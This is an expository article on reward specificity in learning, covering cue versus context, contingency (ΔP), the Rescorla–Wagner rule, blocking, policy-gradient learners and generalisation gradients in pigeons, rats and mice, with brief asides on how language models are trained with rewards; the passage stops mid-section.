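# Reward specificity: whether reinforcement ties behaviour to a cue or to the surrounding situation

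## Cues, contexts and what a reward schedule specifies

Reward specificity is the degree to which rewards single out the event that should trigger a behaviour. An animal or machine-learning system rewarded for acting when an event occurs may learn to respond to that event, or it may instead learn to respond to the place, task or wording that accompanied the rewards. Psychologists have studied this problem in pigeons, rats, mice, dogs and people. It also arises in programs that learn to play games and in language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots, because developers train these partly with rewards.

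A simple example shows the source of the difficulty. A hungry pigeon stands in a box with a small disc, called the key, on one wall. While a tone sounds, some of its pecks at the key bring grain. The tone starts before the bird enters the box and never stops.

After a few sessions the pigeon pecks steadily, but it may not have learned to peck when the tone sounds. The experimenter wanted it to learn this and may well believe it has. A bird that had learned "peck in this box" or "peck at any disc on a wall" would have pecked at the same moments and eaten the same grain. More sessions of the same kind do not help, because they would reward a bird following any of these rules equally.

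### The terms

The tone is the **cue**, the specific event or feature that should trigger the behaviour. The **context** is everything else present when rewards arrive. For the pigeon, this includes the box, its smell and lighting, and the room around it. In a video game, the cue might be a coin and the context the layout of the level. When developers train a language model to refuse harmful requests, the cue is the request, and the context includes the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before the user's words.

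These definitions depend on what the trainer intends. Many psychologists have instead used physical properties, treating cues as brief, discrete events and context as the lasting backdrop with many features. Peschken, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *Extinction context is learned by pigeons, not given by the environment*, point out that the field has no unified definition. They trained seven pigeons on touchscreens in an arena with four arms, then withheld rewards in a different arm, with a different screen colour, until the birds stopped responding. Restoring the original screen colour could revive the old responses more strongly than returning the bird to the original arm, provided that the colour had been on the screen while the bird made its choice. A small patch of colour can evidently act as a context, which fits badly with the idea of a backdrop. In the laboratory, contexts are usually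 boxes that differ in location, smell, look and feel, but Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, also counts time, drug states, hunger and stress as possible contexts.

A **policy** is the learner's rule for choosing actions from what it observes. "Peck when the tone sounds" is one policy and "peck in this box" is another. The term implies nothing about what goes on inside the bird. Two policies differ if they would lead to different actions in some situation, even one that never comes up in training. The pigeon's two candidate policies differ only in situations missing from its training, when this box is silent or when the tone sounds in another box.

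A **reward schedule** is the rule that determines which actions are rewarded and in which situations. **Stimulus control** is the degree to which behaviour changes when a particular stimulus is changed or removed. Rohland (2025), in *Stimulus control*, illustrates it with an experiment by the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who gave rats food for pressing a lever when a light was on and nothing for pressing when it was off. The rats kept pressing in the light and stopped in the dark. Response rates can be used to measure stimulus control. Bouton reports that when rats can earn food only during a 30-second tone, they press about 30 to 40 times a minute while it sounds and 0 to 10 times a minute otherwise. Making the same measurement on the pigeon would require switching off the tone.

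### Which combinations earn reward

At any moment the cue is either present or absent, and the learner either acts or does not. A reward schedule specifies which of these four combinations to reward.

| Schedule | Cue present, learner acts | Cue present, learner does not act | Cue absent, learner acts | Cue absent, learner does not act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue-contingent | reward | nothing | nothing | nothing |
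| Confounded | reward | nothing | never occurs | never occurs |
| Indiscriminate: ignores the cue | reward | nothing | reward | nothing |
| Indiscriminate: ignores the action | reward | reward | nothing | nothing |

Skinner's light and Bouton's tone are each the cue in a **cue-contingent schedule**, which rewards the behaviour only when the cue is present. The pigeon is on a **confounded schedule**, in which the cue and some feature of the context always occur together, so both predict reward equally well. **Indiscriminate reward** arrives whether or not the cue was present, or whether or not the learner acted. The table separates these two cases because they cause different problems, though a careless trainer can combine them and cause the problems in all four columns.

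All four schedules in the table reward acting when the cue is present, and this is the only column in which they all match. A trainer who checks only that the bird gets grain for pecking during the tone therefore can't tell which schedule is in use.

The cue-contingent and confounded schedules in the table deliver rewards on the same occasions. They differ only in that the cue-contingent schedule includes silent periods in which pecking is not rewarded, and the tone experiments described later show how much those periods can matter. Such a silent period is a **contrast case**, a training case that keeps the context and removes the cue. A contrast case can also keep the cue and change the context, but the table has no column for that because it describes a single box. If the trainer runs even a perfectly cue-contingent schedule in only one box, it rewards "peck when the tone sounds" and "peck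 when the tone sounds in this box" equally, so the schedule is still confounded with respect to the box.

### Contingency as a number

Psychologists summarise how much a cue or an action tells a learner about reward with a quantity written ΔP ("delta P") and known as the **contingency**. It is a difference between two probabilities, in which the upright bar means "given":

ΔP for a cue = P(reward | cue) − P(reward | no cue)

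ΔP for an action = P(reward | action) − P(reward | no action)

The value runs from +1 to −1, as *Context and Time in Causal Learning* sets out. At +1 the outcome always follows the action and never occurs without it. At zero the action makes no difference to the outcome, and below zero the outcome is less likely with the action than without it.

Suppose that "reward" means a 0.6 chance of grain in each short interval and "nothing" means no chance. Since reward may depend on both the tone and pecking, it is easiest to hold one fixed while working out the effect of the other. The figures below for the cue assume that the bird pecks in every interval, and those for the action assume that the tone is on.

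- Cue-contingent: the cue's ΔP is 0.6 − 0 = 0.6, and the action's is also 0.6 − 0 = 0.6.
- Ignoring the cue: the cue's ΔP is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, while the action's remains 0.6.
- Ignoring the action: the cue's ΔP is 0.6 − 0 = 0.6, and the action's is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0.
- Confounded: the action's ΔP is 0.6, and the cue's ΔP has no value.

In the last entry, P(reward | no cue) is undefined, because it is a proportion of the intervals without a tone and there were none. The entry is easy to misread as a perfect relationship, since every grain the pigeon ate came with the tone. The same gap occurs in real data. *Instruction on the Scientific Method Provides (Some) Protection Against Illusions of Causality* reports experiments in which people decided on each trial whether to give a patient a drug. The researchers had to exclude everyone who always or never gave it from their contingency analysis, because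 ΔP needs trials both with and without the drug.

ΔP describes the schedule, and experiments are needed to show whether learners are sensitive to it. The classic evidence for cues comes from work with electric shock rather than reward. Rescorla (1968), in *Probability of Shock in the Presence and Absence of CS*, gave one group of rats a 0.4 chance of shock in every two-minute period, with or without a tone. The tone had little or no effect on these rats afterwards. Another group had only a 0.1 chance of shock during the tone and none at other times, and the tone clearly suppressed their lever pressing, a standard sign of fear. This second group had experienced far fewer pairings of tone and shock, but for them the tone signalled a higher chance of shock.

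People are similarly sensitive to how far rewards depend on their own actions. In *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation* (Vaghi, Cardinal and colleagues, 2019), volunteers could press a space bar or not in a series of one-second intervals, some of which ended with a 25-pence reward. In three of the conditions, a press was rewarded with probability 0.6, and only the probability of a free reward for not pressing varied. This manipulation, called **contingency degradation**, lowers ΔP by adding rewards when the action (or cue) is absent, while leaving the original pairing intact. The 27 healthy volunteers pressed in 62 per cent of intervals when there were no free rewards, 38 per cent when the probability of a free reward was 0.3, and 29 per cent when it was 0.6. Their average rating of how far pressing caused the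 reward, on a scale from −100 to 100, fell from 56 to 22 to 10. They may have kept pressing in the last condition, where ΔP was zero, because pressing carried no penalty and the schedule gave them no strong reason to stop.

Neither formula includes the context, although it is always present. *Hippocampal lesions facilitate instrumental learning with delayed reinforcement but induce impulsive choice*, a study of rats, makes it explicit that the animal has to distinguish P(outcome | action + context) from P(outcome | context). Similarly, an animal can learn about a tone only by comparing the probability of the outcome when the tone sounds in the box with its probability in the box alone. The learning rules in the next section try to explain how an animal might make this comparison without explicitly calculating probabilities.

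### Four probe tests

A reward schedule limits what a learner could have learned, but finding out what it did learn requires a test outside the training situation. The experimenter runs four probes, with the cue present or absent in the old context or a new one, and gives no reward so that the test does not train the behaviour being measured. The figures below are invented pecks per minute for four pigeons that would look identical in training.

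| Probe | Learned the cue | Learned the context | Needs cue and context together | Pecks anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue in the old context | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Old context without the cue | 2 | 40 | 2 | 40 |
| Cue in a new context | 40 | 2 | 2 | 40 |
| Neither | 2 | 2 | 2 | 40 |

The top row repeats the training situation, so it doesn't distinguish between birds that learned different things. Turning off the tone in the old box identifies a bird that learned the context. Moving the tone to a new box distinguishes a bird that responds to the tone anywhere from one that responds to it only in the old box. The "neither" probe provides a baseline. Without it, an experimenter could mistake a bird that simply pecks a lot for one that had learned about the tone.

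Real animals seldom fit into just one column. A bird might peck 40 times a minute with both the tone and the old box, 22 with the old box alone, 20 with the tone alone and 2 with neither. Subtracting the baseline of 2, the box contributes 20 pecks and the tone 18, so the bird has learned about both, and in this example the two contributions add up to the 38 pecks above baseline when both are present. In any probe in a new place, the strange box may unsettle a bird enough to stop it pecking, which would look like a failure to learn the cue. Letting the animal get used to the new box first reduces this risk.

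Laboratories that study fear in mice routinely run three of the four probes. *Cued and Contextual Fear Conditioning for Rodents* (2009), a laboratory protocol, begins by pairing a tone with a mild foot shock twice in one chamber. The next day the mouse returns to that chamber for three to five minutes without the tone. It then goes into a chamber that differs in size, lighting, floor texture and smell (the laboratory uses diluted vanilla), where it spends three minutes in silence and three with the tone on. Researchers measure freezing, the absence of all movement except breathing.

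The sample results in the protocol come from a harder version of the task, with a 30-second gap between tone and shock. Mice that had received shocks froze when they returned to the old chamber, and froze more if the shocks had been stronger, while mice that had received none did not freeze. In the new chamber, all the mice froze a little before the tone sounded, but freezing rose significantly during the tone only in the mice that had received shocks. These mice had therefore learned about both the chamber and the tone. Either test alone would have shown only one kind of learning, and without the silent minutes in the new chamber, an observer would have attributed some freezing to the tone that it did not cause.

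The same logic applies to a cue that means "do not act". Brown (1966), in *Conditioned Inhibition and Excitation in Operant Discrimination Learning*, presented a tone with a key of one colour until it became a signal not to respond, then sounded it with a key of another colour that the subjects could clearly tell from the first. The tone suppressed responding to the second key too, so it had not become merely part of a compound with the first.

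### When the context is the right thing to learn

Context learning can be correct. Eelen (2018), in *Classical Conditioning*, a translation of a Dutch text from 1980, describes what happens when an experimenter delivers a visual signal and shocks at random, with no relation between them. The signal acquires no special meaning, and the animal comes to fear the whole experimental context. This fear is well founded, because the shocks do happen in that context and the signal does not predict them.

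Rewards can justify a context policy in the same way. In many experiments, a rat can earn food by pressing a lever at any time during a long session, with no signal. Bouton notes that the box itself can come to control the habit, which weakens when the rat moves to a different box. This isn't a failure of learning, because the rat had only the box to go on.

Training succeeds if the learner acquires the trigger that the trainer intended, so the probes cannot show whether it succeeded unless that intention is stated. A pigeon that pecks 40 times a minute in the silent box is a failure for an experimenter who wanted its pecking to follow the tone. For a colleague who wants steady pecking in that box and regards the tone as noise from a faulty loudspeaker, it is the better of the two pigeons, because it will keep pecking once the loudspeaker is repaired.

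## How cue and context compete for credit

To calculate ΔP, a pigeon would have to tally how often grain arrives with the tone and how often without it. In *A theory of Pavlovian conditioning*, Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner (1972) proposed a rule that gives much the same answer without tallies. Each stimulus has a strength, which reflects how much reward it leads the animal to expect. After every trial, the strengths of the stimuli that were present change slightly in the direction that would have made the expectation more accurate.

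Siegel and Allan (1996), in *The widespread influence of the Rescorla-Wagner model*, trace the model's central idea to Leon Kamin, who suspected that animals learn about an event only to the extent that it surprises them. The model compares the reward with the combined strength of all the stimuli present, whereas earlier theories compared it with the strength of one stimulus at a time. Pearce and Bouton (2001), in *Theories of Associative Learning in Animals*, consider this the model's most important feature. If the box already leads the bird to expect grain, the bird learns little about the tone.

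### The rule, trial by trial

For each stimulus present on a trial,

change in strength = α × β × (λ − V)

Here α is the salience of the stimulus (how noticeable it is), and β is a learning rate that depends on the reward. V is the summed strength of all the stimuli present, and λ is the maximum strength the outcome can support. The difference in brackets is the prediction error, which is the same for all the stimuli present. In the examples below, λ is 1 when reward arrives and 0 when it does not. The strength of an absent stimulus does not change.

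The rule treats the context as one more stimulus, present on every trial. Suppose the tone and the box are equally salient, α × β is 0.2 for both, and both strengths start at zero. The tone sounds on every other trial, and grain arrives only with the tone. On the first trial the error is 1, so the tone and the box each rise to 0.2. On the second trial there is no tone and no grain. The box alone predicts 0.2, so the error is −0.2 and the box falls to 0.16, while the tone stays at 0.2 because it was absent.

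| Trials completed | Strength of the tone | Strength of the box |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 8 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| 20 | 0.71 | 0.17 |
| Very many | 1 | 0 |

The box gains strength at first because it was present when the grain came. It then loses some on each trial without the tone, while the tone loses none because it is always followed by grain. If training stops after eight trials, the bird still expects something from the box alone, even though grain came only with the tone.

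### Where the strengths settle

The strengths stop drifting when the prediction errors average out to zero. On trials without the cue, only the context is present, so its strength settles at the probability of reward without the cue. On trials with the cue, the two strengths must add up to the probability of reward with the cue. The cue's strength is therefore the difference between the two probabilities, ΔP.

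| Reward probability with the cue | Reward probability without the cue | Final cue strength | Final context strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | none: the cue is never absent | cue's share of the total salience | context's share of the total salience |

The last row describes the pigeon whose tone never stops. Any strengths for the tone and the box that add up to 1 predict the grain equally well, so training fixes only their sum. Both strengths start at zero and grow in proportion to salience. If the tone is three times as salient as the box, the tone's strength ends at 0.75 and the box's at 0.25. In the other three rows, salience affects how fast the strengths settle but not their final values.

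Cue strength equals ΔP only if the cue is sometimes absent, training lasts long enough, the context is the only other stimulus that matters, and reward and its absence change the strengths at the same rate. If β is twice as large on rewarded trials as on unrewarded ones, the schedule in the third row gives the cue a final strength of about 0.46 and the context 0.40. When reward is equally likely with and without the cue, however, the cue's final strength is still zero.

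In *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) taught mice that water followed a particular odour on 75 per cent of trials. They then gave some of the mice extra water on trials that had previously had neither odour nor water. This reduced the odour's ΔP from 0.75 to 0.25, and the mice licked less in anticipation when they smelled it. Other mice received the same extra water after a new odour. The original odour's ΔP fell just as far, but these mice licked as much as before. ΔP alone cannot explain the difference, because it was the same in both groups. The Rescorla–Wagner rule can accommodate both results, because the new odour takes the credit that would otherwise go to the context.

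### The experiments that the rule was built to explain

Rescorla's shock experiments predate the rule, and Pearce and Bouton count the rule's explanation of them among its earliest successes. In the first experiment, 24 rats learned to press a lever for food. Rescorla then removed the lever and, in each of five daily sessions, sounded twelve two-minute tones. Eight rats received about 12 shocks per session at random times. Another eight had the same schedule without the shocks that would have fallen outside a tone, which left about 2.4 per session. The last eight also received 2.4 shocks per session, but at random times.

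When the lever was returned and the shocks had stopped, only the rats that had been shocked exclusively during tones pressed much less while the tone sounded. The first group had experienced as many pairings of tone and shock as these rats, and the third group had received as many shocks in total, so neither the number of pairings nor the number of shocks could explain the fear. The two groups described earlier come from the second experiment, which used 80 rats in ten groups. For any given probability of shock during the tone, rats that had received more shocks outside the tone feared it less.

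Rescorla offered two explanations at the time. The tone may have become frightening because it was paired with shock and reassuring because other shocks came without it, with the two effects cancelling when shock was equally likely with and without the tone. He admitted that such an exact balance might be a coincidence. Alternatively, shocks outside the tone might have drawn the rats' attention to other things. The Rescorla–Wagner rule does not depend on an exact balance, because the box comes to predict the shocks and the tone adds nothing to that prediction.

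The experiments did not measure this fear of the box, however. Rats that had received five times as many shocks as others pressed the lever about as fast between tones, when fear of the box should have slowed them. That fear may have faded before the tests began, because all the rats first had two long sessions of lever pressing without shocks. The results fit the rule's account of the tone but give little direct support to its account of the context.

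Wagner, Logan, Haberlandt and Price (1968) studied this competition using stimuli they could switch on and off. They presented a light together with one of two tones. For some animals, the light with the first tone always led to the outcome and the light with the second tone never did. For others, each combination led to the outcome half the time. In both groups, half of the light's appearances ended in the outcome, yet animals responded more to the light by itself when the tones had been uninformative. Psychologists call this effect relative validity. The light resembles a context because it was present on every trial, and it had less control over behaviour when a better predictor was available.

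The rule explains this result less easily than textbook accounts suggest. Suppose all three stimuli are equally salient and start at zero, and the learning rate, β, is the same on rewarded and unrewarded trials. The light's strength then ends at one third in both groups, because the strengths of the two tones add up to the same total and the light faces the same average error. The predicted difference appears only if β is larger on rewarded trials. If it is twice as large, the light ends at 0.33 with informative tones and 0.44 with uninformative ones. Explaining relative validity therefore requires dropping the assumption of equal learning rates, which is the assumption that makes cue strength equal ΔP.

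Kamin discovered blocking. Siegel and Allan describe the basic design: an animal first learns that a light signals shock, then receives the same shock after the light and a tone together. It learns little about the tone, despite many pairings. The order of training is crucial. Theodor (1965), a student at McMaster, recounts that Kamin compared rats trained on one element before the compound of light and noise with rats trained on it afterwards, and found that they reacted differently to the elements. According to the rule, if one element already predicts the shock, there is no error left to strengthen the added element. If the compound comes first, both elements gain strength, and later training with one alone does not reduce the other's strength.

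A context can block a cue in the same way. A pigeon that has eaten grain in a box for a week without a tone already expects grain there. If the trainer then turns on a tone and leaves it on, the rule predicts that the bird will learn almost nothing about it. If the trainer includes silent periods without grain, the expectation attached to the box weakens and the bird eventually learns to expect grain from the tone instead. The bird's history affects how long this takes but not the result, so blocking by a context lasts only as long as the schedule confounds the tone with the box.

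Blocking also occurs when animals work for rewards. In *Blocking the Acquisition of Stimulus Control in Operant Discrimination Learning*, vom Saal (1967) trained four groups of six pigeons to peck on some trials and hold back on others. In the main phase, a tone and a pale red key marked the trials on which to peck, while noise and a pale green key marked the rest. The sounds controlled pecking less in birds that had already learned to use the colours alone than in birds with no earlier training. The other two groups helped rule out simpler explanations, such as a general effect of earlier training. Three smaller experiments tested whether training with sounds would block learning about a visual cue, but the results were inconclusive.

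Even without earlier training, a noticeable stimulus can reduce learning about a weaker one presented with it. Ivan Pavlov described this effect, called overshadowing, in the 1920s. The last row of the table of final strengths gives the rule's prediction for it, with a second cue in place of the context. But salience does not predict what every individual will learn. vom Saal describes a 1961 experiment by Reynolds in which two pigeons learned to tell a white triangle on a red background from a white circle on a green one. They could use either colour or shape, and later tests showed that one bird had learned to use the colour and the other the shape.

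### Why competition is not the whole story

In Kamin's explanation of blocking, and in the Rescorla–Wagner rule, a reward stops producing learning once the animal expects it. Nicholas Mackintosh proposed instead in 1975 that animals pay less attention to the poorer predictors of an outcome and so learn little about them. Pearce and Hall (1980) also attributed blocking to a change in the cue, which they proposed loses its effectiveness. Experiments support both kinds of explanation, and Pearce and Bouton conclude that blocking probably has several causes.

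Attention also explains why animals that have repeatedly heard a tone with no consequences are slower to learn about it when it later signals something. The rule in its simplest form cannot explain this delay, because a stimulus with zero strength followed by no outcome produces no error, so the exposure should change nothing. Rescorla and Wagner acknowledged that exposure might alter a stimulus's salience, but they did not say how.

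The assumption that strengths add together faces a different difficulty. Redhead and Pearce gave pigeons food after one stimulus, A, and after a pair, BC, but not after all three together. If strengths add up, B and C together should produce more pecking than A, so the birds should find it easier to tell BC from the unrewarded ABC than to tell A from ABC. They found it harder. Pearce proposes that an animal learns about the whole pattern in front of it, and that BC looks more like ABC than A does. A bird might likewise learn about "tone in this box" as a single pattern, and then it would make little sense to ask how much credit belongs to the tone. Pearce and Bouton cite other tests with new combinations of stimuli, some favouring whole patterns and some favouring added strengths.

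Cue and context may instead compete when the animal responds, after it has learned about each separately. On this view, a strong context masks what the animal has learned about the cue, so leaving the animal in the box without reward after training should bring out the response to the cue. Matzel and colleagues found this in 1987. The Rescorla–Wagner rule cannot produce this result, because the cue is absent during those later sessions and its strength cannot change. But the masking account also predicts that strengthening the context after training should weaken responding, and it did not do so in the way predicted.

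The effects of context are the hardest evidence for an account of cue and context to explain. Pearce and Bouton review experiments in which a context affected responding to a cue, although separate tests found no sign that the animals expected anything from the context alone. In other experiments, the animals clearly expected something from the context, but this did not affect how they responded to the cue. Pearce and Bouton conclude that a context often determines what a cue means, a role that adding the strengths of cue and context does not capture.

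Finally, the rule divides experience into trials, but there is no natural way to count the trials in a long silence between tones. Researchers developed temporal-difference models, which update predictions from moment to moment, partly to remove this limitation.

Most later theories of conditioning still use some form of error correction, and Siegel and Allan quote a review that found the newer models more complicated and no less prone to failure. The rule is a good first estimate of how a schedule divides credit between cue and context. Its predictions are most reliable for the direction of an effect, and least reliable when the context turns the cue's effect on or off.

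### Learning what to do without learning what to expect

The Rescorla–Wagner rule describes what an animal expects, which does not always determine what it does. Pigeons that see a key light up shortly before food arrives begin to peck the key, and many persist even when every peck cancels the food. Lesaint (2014), in *Modelling animal conditioning with factored representations in dual-learning systems*, reproduces this behaviour by combining a system that learns the value of whole situations with another that attaches value to individual features, such as the lit key.

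Some machine-learning programs can learn without predicting reward. A policy-gradient learner directly adjusts the probabilities of its actions to increase average reward. Developers use these methods to train game-playing agents and language models. A small example shows how such a learner divides credit between cue and context.

Let the learner have a cue weight *c* and a context weight *x*. When the cue is present it acts with probability σ(*c* + *x*), and when the cue is absent it acts with probability σ(*x*). The logistic function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) turns any number into a probability, with zero becoming 0.5. Cue and no-cue trials are equally common. Acting with the cue earns 1, acting without it earns *r*, and not acting earns nothing. The average reward per trial is then

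J = ½ σ(*c* + *x*) + ½ *r* σ(*x*)

The gradient says how much J would rise for a small increase in each weight. The slope of σ is p(1 − p), where p is the current probability of acting. Writing p₁ for that probability with the cue and p₀ for the probability without it,

gradient for the cue weight = ½ p₁(1 − p₁)

gradient for the context weight = ½ p₁(1 − p₁) + ½ *r* p₀(1 − p₀)

Both weights start at zero, so both probabilities start at 0.5 and p(1 − p) is 0.25. The first gradient is therefore 0.125 for the cue weight and 0.125 × (1 + *r*) for the context weight. The last two columns below show the probabilities of acting after one step of size 1.

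| Reward for acting without the cue | Gradient, cue weight | Gradient, context weight | Acts with the cue | Acts without the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| −1 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.50 |

The middle row shows the cue-contingent schedule, under which the learner becomes more likely to act when the cue is absent. Rewards earned with the cue also raise the context weight, because the context is present on those trials, and nothing on the no-cue trials lowers it. More training makes the problem worse because both weights keep growing at the same rate. By the time the learner acts on 90 per cent of cue trials, it also acts on 75 per cent of no-cue trials. When the first figure reaches 99 per cent, the second is about 91 per cent.

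The update after a single trial shows why withholding reward has so little effect. For each weight whose feature is present, the learner makes the change

step size × (reward − baseline) × (action − p)

where the action counts as 1 if the learner acted and 0 if it did not. The baseline is a reference level, often the average reward so far, which makes learning less erratic. With a baseline of zero, an unrewarded trial changes nothing. A positive baseline makes an unrewarded act look like a disappointment, and the update does make acting less likely. But not acting is also unrewarded, and it is equally disappointing, so the update after those trials makes acting more likely. Suppose the learner acts on 80 per cent of no-cue trials. Each act lowers the context weight by 0.2 times the baseline and the step size, and each failure to act raises it by 0.8 times the same amount. The acts are four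 times as common, so the two effects cancel exactly on average. In any particular run the weight may still wander by chance.

To discourage acting without the cue, the trainer has to make it worse than not acting, for example with a penalty of 1. With this penalty, the first gradient for the context weight is zero because the two kinds of trial make equal and opposite contributions. As the learner becomes more likely to act when the cue is present, p₁(1 − p₁) shrinks, the penalties outweigh the rewards, and the context weight turns negative. Rewarding the learner with 1 for not acting when the cue is absent, and giving nothing for acting, has the same effect on the gradient, since only the difference in reward between the two actions matters.

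A small penalty for every act also works, but slowly. With a penalty of 0.1, the first gradient is 0.1125 for the cue weight and 0.1 for the context weight, so acting without the cue at first becomes more likely. The context weight begins to fall only when the learner is acting on nearly every cue trial. Pecking takes effort and time that a pigeon could spend on something else, so a bird probably always incurs some such penalty, while a program does only if its designer has included one.

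A value learner, which estimates how much reward each action will bring, responds differently to a missing reward. *Learning to predict*, a textbook chapter on conditioning, explains that such simple prediction rules are also based on gradients. These gradients reduce prediction error, while the policy learner's increase reward. Suppose a value learner applies the Rescorla–Wagner rule each time it acts. If its estimate for acting in the silent box is 0.26 and no reward follows, the error is −0.26 and the estimate falls. The learner ends up with a value of 1 for the cue and 0 for the context.

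Even so, the value learner gains nothing by holding back in silence, because acting and not acting are both worth zero there. If it breaks ties at random, it will act half the time, which is better than the policy learner's 91 per cent but still poor stimulus control. Unlike the policy learner, however, it will hold back as soon as acting carries any penalty, however small.

How often the policy learner acts without the cue also depends on how it represents silence. The example used 1 for the cue's presence and 0 for its absence, so only the context weight affected the probability of acting in silence. If silence is represented as −1 instead, the learner acts with probability σ(*x* − *c*) when the cue is absent. With no reward for acting in silence, the cue and context weights still rise together, but now they cancel on no-cue trials and the probability of acting stays at 0.5. How far rewarded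 behaviour spreads to unrewarded situations thus depends on how much those situations have in common with the rewarded one in the learner's representation. Psychologists measure this spread in animals with generalisation gradients.

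## Withholding reward when the cue is absent

A **generalisation gradient** is a curve that shows how much an animal responds to stimuli that differ by degrees from the training stimulus. In a well-known 1956 experiment, Norman Guttman and Harry Kalish rewarded pigeons with grain for pecking a key lit with one pure colour. They then stopped the rewards, showed each bird many colours in random order and measured how fast it pecked at each. The birds pecked fastest at the training colour and more slowly at colours further from it. Crowley (1977), in *Stimulus control of lever-holding responses by rats along a light intensity dimension*, explains that one bird could supply a whole curve because grain had been available only at irregular intervals during training, and pigeons trained this way keep pecking for a long time after the grain stops.

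The steeper the gradient, the more behaviour changes when the stimulus changes. If the gradient is flat, the animal responds just as much to stimuli quite unlike the original, so the feature the experimenter varied does not control its behaviour. This conclusion applies only to that feature. A bird that pecks equally often during tones of every pitch may be ignoring sound, or it may have learned to peck whenever it hears any sound, and only a test in silence would distinguish these possibilities.

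### A tone and silence

In *Effects of discrimination training on auditory generalization* (1960), Jenkins and Harrison measured how pigeons' pecking varied with pitch after two kinds of training. All the birds earned grain by pecking while a 1000 Hz tone sounded. One group was trained only with the tone on, while the other also had silent periods in which pecking earned nothing. Jenkins and Harrison then tested both groups without grain, using tones from 300 to 3500 Hz. The tone-only birds pecked at about the same rate whatever the pitch. The birds trained with silent periods pecked most around 1000 Hz, and their pecking fell steeply at higher and lower pitches.

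The tone-only birds experienced silence without grain only in the dark. *Chapter 7*, a psychology textbook's account of attention and categorisation, reports that the lights were sometimes turned off to stop these birds from pecking, and that the tone came on when the lights did. The lights therefore signalled grain just as reliably as the tone. The other birds also had silence with the lights on. Withholding reward when the cue is absent can separate the cue from a rival signal only if the rival is still present.

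The Rescorla–Wagner rule predicts that periods of silence without reward will weaken the lit box's association with reward, and Pavlov saw a similar change in his dogs. Dinsmoor (1995), in the tutorial *Stimulus Control*, quotes Pavlov's remark that the whole experimental room at first acquired conditioned properties, then gradually lost them as the dog came to respond to one particular signal. Pavlov treated the time between signals simply as a gap between trials, but Dinsmoor argues that it served the same function as the dark periods in which Skinner's rats pressed the lever without reward.

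This change can be slow. Dinsmoor describes an experiment in which Millenson and Dent (1971) followed animals for 80 sessions in which a signal warned of shock. When the shocks began, the animals worked much less for food both with and without the signal. Their responding without the signal recovered only after further training.

Training with silence also made the pigeons sensitive to pitch, although their schedule did not require it. They heard no tone other than 1000 Hz until the test, so a bird that pecked at any sound would have earned just as much grain as one that pecked only at 1000 Hz.

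### An unrewarded tone close to the cue

In a study published in 1962, Jenkins and Harrison rewarded pecking at 1000 Hz and withheld reward at 950 Hz, less than a semitone lower. Telling these tones apart requires the bird to use pitch, whereas telling a tone from silence does not. Training with two similar stimuli often produces a steeper gradient and can also shift its peak. In **peak shift**, an animal responds most to a stimulus that never earned it a reward, which lies beyond the rewarded stimulus in the direction away from the one trained without reward. After training at 1000 and 950 Hz, for example, a bird might peck fastest at 1050 Hz.

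In 1937, Kenneth Spence proposed an explanation in which reward builds a tendency to respond and withholding reward builds an opposing tendency. Both tendencies spread to similar stimuli, and the animal's behaviour reflects the difference between them. The figures below are invented, and the tones are equal steps apart.

| Tone | Tendency to peck | Opposing tendency | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
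| Two steps below the rewarded tone | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| One step below (the unrewarded tone) | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| The rewarded tone | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| One step above | 80 | 15 | 65 |
| Two steps above | 50 | 0 | 50 |

Withholding reward for the tone one step below the rewarded tone takes 40 points off the rewarded tone but only 15 off the tone above it, so the higher tone ends up ahead.

Other psychologists explained the shift as a move away from something unpleasant. Terrace held that the unrewarded stimulus becomes aversive, and Bloomfield that the animal reacts to a change for the worse. Klein (1973), in *Excitation, Inhibition, and Discrimination Learning in a Free-Operant Avoidance Situation*, tested these ideas with pigeons that pressed a treadle to postpone electric shocks. For four of the birds, a 1000 Hz tone meant that shocks were due unless they pressed, and a 1500 Hz tone meant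 that none would come. The birds learned to stop pressing during the 1500 Hz tone. Because that tone signalled safety, they had no obvious reason to avoid it, yet their responses still shifted away from it, towards tones below 1000 Hz.

Klein used two more groups of four to measure the tendency to press and the opposing tendency separately. Subtracting one from the other gave a curve of the right shape but underestimated the size of the shift. The results favour Spence's account over the idea of a retreat, at least for animals avoiding shock.

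Peak shift is not reliable with tones. Schwartz (1989), in *Inter- and intradimensional discrimination and generalization of the pigeon nictitating membrane response*, reports that only one of two birds showed it in Jenkins and Harrison's 1962 work. Moore (1972) conditioned rabbits to close their third eyelid at one tone and not at another. The peak moved in 7 of 9 rabbits when the contrasting tone was the lower of the two, but in only 4 of 21 when it was the higher. Spence's subtraction alone does not predict this difference.

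A close contrast case is also harder to learn from. Klein's birds took an average of 29 sessions to separate the two tones. Birds separating a tone from white noise took about 11, and five of those eight finished in ten sessions, the fewest the procedure allowed.

Some learners may get nothing from a contrast case that is too similar to the cue. In *Discrimination training affects stimulus generalization in mice during Pavlovian eyeblink conditioning*, mice heard a 10 kHz tone before a puff of air to the eye. When the contrasting tone had been 4 kHz, the mice blinked on about 73 per cent of test trials at 10 kHz and about 30 per cent at 2 kHz. When it had been 9 or 9.5 kHz, pitch had no statistically significant effect on blinking. Those groups had only eight and six mice, so the test could have missed a shallow gradient, but mice cannot learn which of two tones matters if they cannot hear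 the difference.

### Are unrewarded trials necessary?

Guttman and Kalish's pigeons had seen only one colour during training, yet they pecked less at the others. This result contradicts what the flat gradient of the tone-only birds suggests, that a cue gains no control until the learner has gone unrewarded in its absence.

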